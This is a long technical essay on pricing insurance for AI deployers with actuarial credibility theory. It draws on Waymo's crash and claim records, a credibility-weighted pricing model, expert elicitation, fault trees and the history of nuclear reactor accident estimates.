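Suppose a deployer's incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown frequency λ per million tasks. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with shape α and rate β. Its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β². β is measured in millions of tasks and is not a failure rate, despite its name.

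The deployer then has x incidents in t million tasks. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of that record. Leaving out constants,

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) × λ^x × e^(−tλ) = λ^(α+x−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape α + x and rate β + t. Its mean is

(α + x) / (β + t) = [t/(t + β)] × (x/t) + [β/(t + β)] × (α/β)

The result is the credibility formula with Z = t/(t + β). Bühlmann's method gives the same weight because the average variance within risks equals the mean, α/β, and the variance between risks is α/β², so K = v/a = β. In effect, the prior adds α incidents and β million tasks to the deployer's record.

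### One clean record, two estimates

Suppose the collective averages 2 incidents per million tasks and a deployer has had none in one million tasks. Two insurers agree on both facts but disagree about how much incident rates differ between deployers.

One insurer thinks they differ widely and uses a gamma prior with shape 0.5 and rate 0.25. The mean is 0.5/0.25, or 2, and the variance is 8. Under this prior, about half of all deployers have fewer than 1 incident per million tasks, while a few have a great many. The weight is

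Z = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

and the estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 incidents per million tasks.

The other insurer thinks that deployers are much alike and uses shape 5 and rate 2.5. The mean is again 2, but the variance is only 0.8, and just 11% of deployers have a rate below 1. The weight is

Z = 1 / (1 + 2.5) = 0.29

and the estimate is 0.71 × 2 = 1.43.

Both insurers use the same mean and the same data, so their estimates differ only because they assume different spreads between deployers. If an average incident cost $100,000, the expected loss on the next million tasks would be $40,000 for one insurer and $143,000 for the other.

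| Incidents in one million tasks | Estimate if deployers differ widely (Z = 0.8) | Estimate if deployers are much alike (Z = 0.29) | Estimate by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 2.57 | 2.12 |

The insurer that assumes wide differences triples its estimate after a single incident, so it has to be especially sure that the clean record is accurate. An unreported failure, or a dispute over whether AI caused a loss, would change the other insurer's estimate much less.

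The deployer's record is too short to settle the disagreement. The chance of a million tasks without a failure is 45% under the wide prior and 19% under the narrow one, so the record favours the wide prior by only 2.4 to 1. More data would eventually bring the two insurers' estimates closer together, but the insurer with the narrow prior would need ten million tasks without a failure before its estimate fell to 0.4.

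A prior also lets an insurer state the probability that the true rate is below a given limit, which the rule of three does not allow. There is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.5 incidents per million tasks under the wide prior, and below 2.6 under the narrow one. Each figure is only as reliable as its prior, and finding a defensible prior from outside evidence is a separate problem.

### When the assumptions fail for AI

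The calculation assumes that the deployer is comparable with the rest of the collective. Members' rates may differ, since K allows for that, but nothing known in advance should suggest that this deployer is better or worse than the others. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same foundation model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their guardrails, prompts, retrieved information and where they are deployed. Sharing a model provider is therefore a poor test of whether deployers are comparable.

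An unsuitable collective distorts the estimate most when the deployer has had no incidents. The deployer's own rate is then zero, so the estimate is (1 − Z) × the collective rate, and any error in that rate carries over in proportion. Suppose that the deployer in the example runs agents that can delete databases, and that such agents average 20 incidents per million tasks instead of 2. With the same Z of 0.29, the estimate should be 14.3, not 1.43. The insurer could put these agents in a class of their own, but that class would have fewer members from which to estimate K. Under US professional standards, actuaries should consider how uniform both the firm's record and the outside data are, but doing so doesn't remove this trade-off.

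The formula also assumes that each deployer's rate stays stable. Mowbray warned that even a dependable rate may not predict the next period unless conditions remain the same. Bühlmann observed that nearly all actuarial work until then had let risks differ from one another but assumed that each stayed the same over time. An AI deployer's rate can change as soon as the provider updates the model. Suppose a deployer ran 10 million tasks before an update and 200,000 after it, all without an incident. Under the wide prior, counting all the tasks gives an estimate of 0.05 incidents per million, while counting only those after the update gives 1.11. The right estimate depends on how much the update changed, which the formula doesn't include.

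Finally, incidents must be independent once the deployer's true rate is known. A textbook chapter also titled *Credibility* explains that last year's claims still help to predict next year's because they reveal something about the quality of the risk, not because one claim causes another.

AI agents can easily violate this condition, because an agent may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone stops it. If incidents come in batches of ten, the variance of the count is ten times its mean. Under the wide prior, the variance within risks then rises from 2 to 20 while the variance between deployers stays the same, so K rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The weight on a million tasks of experience falls from 0.8 to 0.29, and the estimate for the clean deployer rises from 0.4 to 1.43. An insurer that ignored the batches would give far too much credit for a clean record.

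Failures can also be linked across deployers. If a hundred firms use the same model, one defect may cause failures at all of them in the same week, and a hundred clean records may provide little more evidence about that defect than one. Adding members to the collective then makes its average little more reliable. Whitney and Mowbray both set such events aside. Whitney excluded catastrophes from his theory, and the committee left out catastrophic losses above a certain point. Mowbray warned that the dependability test was unsuitable, unless greatly modified, for industries such as coal mining, where a single accident could kill many workers.

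## Credibility tested on driverless cars and changing software

Credibility theory needs counted failures, known exposure and a group of comparable risks, and most AI products lack at least one of these. Driverless taxis come closest to having all three. Operators in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo publishes its mileage, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so its record tests the formula's assumption that each risk stays the same.

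### Waymo's crashes and claims

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), operators don't have to report their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash per mile.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. But the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag notes. At the average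 human rate, a driver would have about two such crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the comparison greatly.

Insurance claims are rarer still. An early study of 3.8 million Waymo miles found no injury claims, so the rule of three puts the rate below 0.79 per million miles. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, then extended the study to 25.3 million miles. They found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury (recounted in Jang 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*).

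Waymo's cars had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.29. At the bottom of the interval, 0.24 claims would be expected over that distance, and the chance of two or more would be 2.5%. At the top, 7.2 would be expected, and the chance of two or fewer would be 2.5%. Human drivers in the same areas had about 1 claim per million miles, so the study could show that Waymo's cars caused fewer injury claims. But an insurer could not use the interval to set a price, because its top is 30 times its bottom.

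The record has since grown tenfold. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its published rates and differences from the human benchmark imply 183 crashes with a reported injury and three with a serious injury or death. The table lists these figures with the older ones and a recent count by Jang of all the crashes Waymo had to report.

| Event | Period | Waymo count | Million miles | Rate per million miles | Human rate |
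|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to NHTSA | June 2025 to April 2026 | 648 | 116 | 5.59 | No comparable figure |
| Crash that a driver would report to police | 2021 to 2024 | 64 | 50 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crash with any reported injury | To June 2026 | 183 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Property-damage claim | Study published in 2024 | 9 | 25.3 | 0.36 | About 3 |
| Bodily-injury claim | Study published in 2024 | 2 | 25.3 | 0.08 | About 1 |
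| Crash with serious injury or death | To June 2026 | 3 | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The rate falls 500-fold from the top row to the bottom, so a "crash rate" for Waymo means little unless we know which crashes it includes. Many reported crashes are trivial. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

The human injury rate is adjusted upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, when no occupant can be injured. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, a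 measure that doesn't depend on who is on board.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much harder to compare. NHTSA (2026) estimates that US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3.0 / 1.10 × 100 million ≈ 273 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that. RAND researchers did the same calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09. They got 275 million miles, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* presented as a reason why proof might take hundreds of years of test driving. Waymo had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, as EVMagz reported, and added about 175 million in the next twelve months. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about a year and a half.

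Waymo has now driven almost exactly the required number of miles, but the calculation also requires zero deaths, and Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. A single death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the test the first time.

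The target fatality rate also changes over time. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, and testing against that rate would require 303 million miles. The national rate also includes driving on rural highways, which is a poor match for taxi driving on city streets.

### Credibility weights for four cities

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers shows whether the cars are safer, but an insurer needs to set a price, including for cities where the cars have hardly driven. Jang addresses this problem using the 648 crashes from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, first with the Bühlmann–Straub formula and then with a larger model.

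| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The collective rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles. For Phoenix, with the weight to three decimals, the blend is

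0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37

All four weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record and the collective record get equal weight. Austin's own rate is by far the highest, but its blended rate is level with those of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Waymo's published totals imply about 116 million miles over the period. Jang estimated each city's mileage by dividing these miles according to the city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. This overstates Phoenix's mileage, because the city had almost half of Waymo's miles by June 2025 but a much smaller share of the miles driven afterwards. Subtracting the city totals for June 2025 from those for June 2026 gives Phoenix 27% of the year's miles in these four cities, compared with Jang's 40%, and Austin 11%, compared with Jang's 6%.

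With those shares, the rates become 7.0 in San Francisco, 6.0 in Austin, 5.3 in Los Angeles and 4.2 in Phoenix. These are approximations too, because the twelve months don't match Jang's period exactly. But the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest falls from 3.5 to about 1.7, and Austin no longer has the highest rate. An error in the 116 million total, which Jang says could be anywhere from 100 to 130 million, would change all four rates by the same proportion.

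Waymo's injury crash rates also suggest that the cities are fairly similar, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If all five cities that Waymo lists (the fifth is Atlanta) had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences this large nearly one time in five. Human drivers' injury crash rates in those cities differ more than threefold, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

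An insurer would have to convert any of these crash rates into claim rates. Jang warns that the reported-crash rate is roughly ten times the liability claim rate in the 2024 study, because operators must report crashes regardless of fault.

### Cities, versions and similarity

Jang's larger model estimates the crash rate λ for each city, software version and quarter:

log λ = β₀ + road and weather effects + α(city) + γ(version) + δ(city and version)

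Here β₀ sets the general level of the rate. The effects add on the log scale, so they multiply the rate, and an effect of 0.7 about doubles it. The city effect α covers local danger that the road and weather measurements miss. The version effect γ raises or lowers a software version's rate in every city, and δ raises or lowers it in one city. Each kind of effect has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, whose width the model estimates from the data. The estimate for a city with few crashes therefore stays close to the average, much as it does when Z is small.

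Jang shows that if α is the only effect, the weight on a city's own record is approximately

Z = N / (N + 1/τ²)

where N is the city's number of crashes and τ is the standard deviation of the city effects. The fitted model puts that standard deviation at 0.38, so 1/τ² is 6.9 and Austin's 74 crashes would get a weight of 0.91. The weight in the table is 0.12. The two differ because this formula assumes only Poisson luck around a steady rate. For the table, Jang measured how much the rates within each city varied between versions and quarters, and found far more variation than luck would produce. Whether Austin's record deserves a weight of 0.12 or 0.91 depends on whether that extra variation is real.

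Finally, the model accounts for similarity between cities. An ordinary credibility formula treats every pair of cities alike, but San Francisco's record should be more informative about Boston than about Denver. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small hexagons and described each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A neural network learned to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging the hexagons' positions gives each city a position, and the distance between two cities' positions determines their similarity score, from 0 to 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Denver and Austin 0.76. In the model, the effects of similar cities tend to be correlated, so the estimate for a new city draws most on data from the cities it resembles.

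### The hold-out test

Jang tested the model by fitting it to three of the four cities and predicting the number of crashes in the fourth, repeating this for each city. The score is the sum, over the four cities, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual count. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Single pool: one rate for all cities | −133 |
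| Independent city effects | −28 |
| Learned similarity between cities | −30 |

The single pool does badly mainly because of Phoenix, which accounts for −87 of its −133. It predicts about 345 crashes there from the other three cities' data, but Phoenix had 134. That gap comes largely from the way Jang divided the miles among the cities. If each city's share were based on the year's growth, the single pool would predict about 194 crashes in Phoenix, and its total score would improve to about −38. The other models would probably improve too, so city effects may still be worth including, but the case for them is much weaker than the scores of −133 and −28 make it look.

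The learned similarity did slightly worse than no similarity. The two-point difference means little, because Jang found that the ranking of the models with city effects changed between runs of the fitting procedure. Two simpler measures of similarity also scored about −30.

To test whether four cities were too few, Jang simulated data in which cities resembled one another in the way the network had learned. With four cities and 648 crashes, the similarity model still showed no advantage over independent effects in about a quarter of the runs. In a second simulation, with more cities and 40 crashes in each, the learned similarity needed about twelve cities to beat a simpler measure, based on raw differences between cities' features, in 80% of runs. Because Jang built the benefit into the simulated data, about twelve cities are needed to detect it if it exists. Until an insurer has data from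 that many cities, it has no evidence that this similarity measure improves a price.

### Forecasts for new cities

Jang then forecast crash rates for three cities outside the data. The median forecasts are 0.68 per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. All three are far below Phoenix's 2.9, the lowest rate observed in the four cities. The 95% intervals for Miami and Boston include the average of 5.59, but Denver's upper limit is 3.9.

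Nothing in the data suggests that these three cities are so much safer. The likely reason is that Jang's formula for a new city includes the general level, the road and weather effects and the city effect, but leaves out the version effect. About 99% of the crashes involved one version, the fifth-generation system with version 10 of the software, which has an estimated effect of 1.81 in the model. Since e^1.81 is about 6.1, the formula gives roughly a sixth of the crash rate of the version Waymo was mostly running.

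Putting the term back gives medians of about 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the observed range. The correction is rough because the model can't separate the general level from the version effect very precisely, but it removes the anomaly. An insurer that used the published medians would have charged about a sixth of the right price.

The same omission affects Jang's example of learning from a city's first million miles. The example treats three crashes as a bad start and raises the Denver estimate from 0.98 to 1.76. But at the average observed rate, a fleet would have three or fewer crashes in its first million miles only 19% of the time, so three would be a fairly good start.

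The version effects look doubtful. The model gives the two rarer versions effects of −0.82 and −0.96, which means that the dominant version crashed 14 to 16 times as often per mile. Software can differ that much, but the gap may instead come from how the study divided Waymo's miles between versions. Waymo's public figures don't split the miles by version, and Jang doesn't state how the study did so. If the study gave the rarer versions more miles than they drove, they would look much safer than they were. The same error would exaggerate the variation within each city and so lower the four cities' credibility weights. Jang acknowledges that public data contain little information about versions and that an insurer with mileage for every update could do better.

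### Discounting old data

Waymo pools all its software releases when it compares itself with human drivers, partly because smaller groups would make the statistics weaker. Its figures suggest that the risk has fallen. An example on its website uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026, the published rates imply 80 in 271.3 million. That leaves 46 crashes in the 200 million miles in between, or 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. Changes in Waymo's counting rules or mix of cities may explain some of this, but the difference is too large to be luck. An insurer that averaged over all the miles would get 0.29 and overestimate the recent rate by more than a quarter.

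A version effect is one way to allow for such changes. It treats each release as related to earlier ones but not identical to them. To fit it, an insurer needs exposure for each version and enough versions to estimate how much they differ.

Discounting is simpler. The insurer counts each old task, and each old incident, as a fraction of a new one. Take the earlier deployer with 10 million clean tasks before an update and 200,000 after it, and the wide gamma prior, which acts like 0.5 incidents in 0.25 million tasks. If the insurer counts each old task as a tenth of a new one, the effective exposure is

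0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2 million tasks

and the estimate is

0.5 / (0.25 + 1.2) = 0.34 incidents per million tasks

This falls between the earlier estimates of 0.05, which counts the old tasks at full weight, and 1.11, which excludes them. If the old tasks count at a hundredth of their full weight, the estimate is 0.91. The discount affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, so if an insurer chooses it by intuition, the estimate mostly reflects that intuition.

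Evolutionary credibility derives the discount from the speed at which the risk changes. Hans Gerber and Donald Jones (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, studied when an actuary can revise an estimate with a formula of this kind:

new estimate = Z × latest result + (1 − Z) × previous estimate

Suppose a deployer runs a million tasks a quarter and averages about 2 incidents. The variance due to luck in one quarter, v, is then 2. Suppose also that each quarterly update moves the true rate up or down at random, with a variance w of 1. Let P be the variance of the error in the estimate just before a quarter's results arrive. The best weight on those results is

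Z = P / (P + v)

The results reduce the error variance to (1 − Z) × P, and the next update adds w to it. After enough quarters the reduction and the addition balance, so that

Z × P = w, or P² / (P + v) = w

With v = 2 and w = 1, the solution is P = 2, which gives Z = 0.5. The latest quarter gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. All the quarters more than a year old together get about 6%. If the updates changed nothing, w would be zero and every quarter would count equally.

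This version assumes that an update is as likely to help as to hurt, and that the old rate is the best starting guess for the new one. These assumptions are reasonable for routine releases but harder to defend when a provider replaces the whole AI model. An insurer may then prefer to move the estimate back towards the collective, as the discount in the gamma example does. For rates near zero, the calculation should also use the logarithm of the rate, as Jang's does, because an incident rate can't be negative.

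### Whether loss models must lag behind AI

Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents change too fast for this kind of modelling to keep up. The length of task that agents can handle doubles about every four months, so agents at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks about eight times as long as at the start. Two-year-old claims come from agents that could only handle tasks about one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can. New uses, safeguards and weaknesses appear about as quickly, and customers change their own systems between renewals. They conclude that loss data will lose their value within months, and that insurers can't rely on past losses alone.

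One reply is that a model can include the change. Nguyen and Orfanos (2026) make a related distinction for weather in *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*. They write that credibility theory assumes the future will resemble a weighted average of the past, while a catastrophe model can use physics to simulate a storm no one has ever seen. An actuary who knows how a risk responds to changing conditions can estimate it under new ones.

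For AI agents, a better unit of exposure might account for some of the change in failure rates. Suppose an agent causes one serious incident per million hours of work, whatever the task. If its tasks grow from one hour to eight, the rate per million tasks rises from 1 to 8, so an insurer that relies on past rates per task will underestimate the risk, while one that uses hourly rates will not. But nobody has established that the hourly rate stays constant, and AI failure rates have no equivalent of the conservation laws that weather models rely on. The hourly rate could fall as models become more reliable, or rise because a long task gives an early mistake more time to spread.

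The evolutionary model shows the limits of this reply. In the example above, P stays at 2 however many years of history the insurer has, so the typical error in the estimate is √2, or 1.4 incidents per million tasks, on a rate of about 2. More tasks per quarter would reduce the error only up to a point. With 100 million tasks a quarter, luck has almost no effect on the observed rate and Z rises to 0.98. The typical error is still about 1, because old data can't show how the next update will change the rate. Modelling change can prevent false confidence in an old record, but it can't supply that missing information.

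How serious this is depends on how much updates change the failure rate, which growth in the length of tasks doesn't measure. Waymo's airbag-crash rate roughly halved while its cars drove another 200 million miles. That is a large change, but an estimate that discounts older data could keep up with it. Agents may change faster, but insurers may also learn about them faster, since Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about eight months for agents and ten years for cars.

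Waymo evaluates each candidate release before its cars use it on the road, so it doesn't rely on its past record to approve new software either. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do something similar by using performance test scores to help set prices. Insurers would then have some evidence about a new version before it produces any claims.

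## Where outside estimates come from

Jang could take a collective rate from Waymo's own crashes. An insurer of AI agents has no comparable pool of data, so it must get both the average rate and how much the rate varies between deployers from other sources. It can borrow them from comparable risks, ask experts, or calculate a rate from the probabilities of the steps that lead to a failure.

### Records of comparable risks

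An insurer that wants to cover an AI tax adviser might start with the claims record of human accountants. Suppose 1,000 accountants each prepare 500 returns a year and together face 20 claims a year for serious errors, or 40 claims per million returns. If tests suggest the AI makes serious errors half as often, the starting estimate is 20 claims per million returns.

This conversion can go wrong. Claims cover only the errors that a client noticed and pursued. The test questions may be easier than real tax returns. An AI system can also repeat one mistake for every client, so the human record could give the right average and still badly understate how much losses vary from year to year.

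Cyberattacks and software outages are closer to AI failures in this respect, because one flaw can hit many firms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews how insurers have priced them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' losses that year were 32.4% of their premiums. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. But cyber losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to attackers exploiting weaknesses created by the move to remote work during the pandemic. Insurers could not have predicted this from the earlier cyber record.

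Trout concludes that insurers price the dangers they have foreseen fairly well and fail badly on the others. The evidence that they price foreseen dangers well is a little weaker than it looks, because exclusions and limits also kept cyber insurance profitable. An insurer can make money with a poor estimate of the rate if its policy doesn't cover the worst cases.

The choice of comparison classes also affects how much a deployer's own record counts. Suppose three classes have 1, 2 and 6 incidents per million tasks, which gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 7. A gamma prior with that mean and variance carries as much weight as 0.43 million tasks of experience. If a deployer has completed a million tasks without an incident, its own record gets a credibility weight of 0.70, and its estimated rate is 0.9 per million. If the insurer drops the worst class, the mean halves to 1.5, but the variance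 falls to 0.5 and the credibility weight to 0.25. The deployer's estimate rises to 1.1 because its own record now counts for less.

### Structured expert judgement

When no record is close enough, an analyst can ask experts. The analyst asks each expert for quantiles instead of a single number, because quantiles show how unsure the expert is. An expert might say there is a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.2 incidents per million tasks, an even chance that it is below 2, and a 95% chance that it is below 15. The analyst then fits a probability distribution to those three points.

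*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's reasoning and then revise. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round study typically lasts three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One US study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Few insurers would pay for a study that large to price insurance for a chatbot, and its results would be out of date because the chatbot would have changed in the meantime.

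The analyst must then decide how much weight to give each expert. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 such quantities. The first expert's ranges contain the truth 18 times, as expected with good calibration, and the second's only 10 times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about seven times in a million, so Cooke's scheme gives the second expert almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, it favours those with narrower ranges. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI, since someone who knows last year's incident counts may have no special insight into next year's agents.

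Finally, the analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is right if the insurer thinks one of the experts is correct but can't tell which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy guesses at the same number. Using the ordinary average makes the premium about five times higher.

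### Multiplying the probabilities of steps

Experts may find it easier to judge the parts of a failure than the whole. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes quantitative risk modelling as splitting a scenario into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. A fault tree does this by working backwards from the failure to its possible causes, and an event tree does it by working forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes.

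Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete live data once in 10,000 tasks, the permission check misses one such command in 20, and one backup in 10 fails. If the steps are independent, the chance of permanent loss is

1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million tasks

or 0.5 per million. Two kinds of mistake can ruin this estimate. One is dependence. If a badly configured account disables both the permission check and the backup, the backup may fail half the time when the check has failed. The rate is then 2.5 per million, five times higher. A Bayesian network allows for this by making each step's probability depend on the steps or conditions that influence it.

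The other mistake is to leave out a route to the failure, which always lowers the estimate. If the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, at a rate of 3 per million, the true total is 3.5 per million and the tree's estimate of 0.5 is seven times too low. Errors in the step probabilities also multiply. If each of five probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five, or 32 if all the errors are in the same direction.

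*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method suits AI less well than machinery. The method assumes that analysts can list the ways a system may fail, but language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Bayesian networks also need many probabilities, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones. The paper draws partly on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

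### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined expert judgement with Bayesian networks. They built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each calculates

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

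The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor assuming that AI gives attackers negligible help. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security test problems up to a given difficulty.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates for only one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In each of two rounds, with a discussion in between, they were each asked for about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight.

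The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the test problem was harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing it. The pooled estimate of total harm was so skewed that its mean was above the upper quartile, which means the highest few values largely determined the expected loss.

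An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should arguably give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's answers followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts held unusual views with great confidence, though this doesn't prove them wrong, since the group could have been mistaken.

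For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. They could compare these simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities, which made up most of the inputs, were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

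In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the skewed baseline ranges, which lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and this evidence supports their advice.

An insurer could use such a model for attacks on its policyholders, but not for an agent's own mistakes. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) models such mistakes, again using values that experts assigned rather than rates measured in use. Its method for combining controls covers one path at a time and doesn't yet extend to several agents with overlapping safeguards.

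### Insurers and engineers on reactor accidents

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where a causal model can be checked against another outside estimate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault and event trees. Norman Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A 1981 study inferred a rate of about once in 400 reactor-years from insurers' premiums. Trout treats both figures as rates of core damage and cites a 1992 review as evidence that the insurers were more accurate.

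The two figures describe slightly different events. The 1 in 400 is for accidents that would use up an insurer's cover, roughly those that close a reactor for good. A melted core would do that, but so could other accidents, so the insurers' figure should be higher even if both groups agreed about the danger. It also comes from premiums charged in 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so it is hardly a forecast. The 1992 review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), does not mention insurers. It reports that the risk had fallen since the 1970s and that its absolute level was very uncertain.

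Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, makes a fairer comparison using a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former state insurance commissioner, presented in 1973. Insurers then charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover in the highest layer and spent about 42% of that on expenses. That left $580 per million to pay claims, which implies an annual chance of about 1 in 1,700 of an accident that large.

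The Three Mile Island accident led to $25 million in damage settlements. Insurers' premiums implied that a loss of that size would occur once in 1,060 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study implied once in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. A single event leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about once in 20,000 reactor-years to once in 90. But the accident was about 20 times as likely under the insurers' rate as under the study's.

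The insurers may have been right partly by luck. Wood notes that a premium also reflects profit and dislike of risk, and that the manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The 1 in 1,700 figure may therefore reflect a minimum price more than the insurers' view of how likely a reactor accident was. The engineers' error is easier to explain, because nobody can be sure they have listed every way an accident could happen.

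Near misses support the higher rates too. Analysts estimated the probability that each serious malfunction would lead to core damage, added up those probabilities and divided by the number of reactor-years. The NRC (1982) circulated their estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. An AI deployer could do the same with commands that a safeguard blocked, if the deployer could judge how often the safeguard would have failed.

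The insurers' estimate looks less accurate against the longer record. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE, counts severe accidents at five reactors in nearly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 3,000. A broader definition of core damage gives 1 in 1,400. On the narrower count, the estimate of 1 in 400 was about seven times too high and the estimate of 1 in 20,000 about seven times too low. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, so the narrower count rests on only three separate disasters.

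### How slowly clean experience changes a pessimistic prior

Suppose an insurer in the 1970s had given equal belief to 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000, treating them as rates of the same event. The mean rate would be

0.5 × 1/400 + 0.5 × 1/20,000 = 0.001275, or about 1 in 780

Suppose 400 reactor-years pass without an accident. The chance of this is e^(−1), or 37%, at the higher rate and e^(−0.02), or 98%, at the lower one. Belief in the higher rate falls to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.98), or 27%, and the mean rate falls to about 1 in 1,400.

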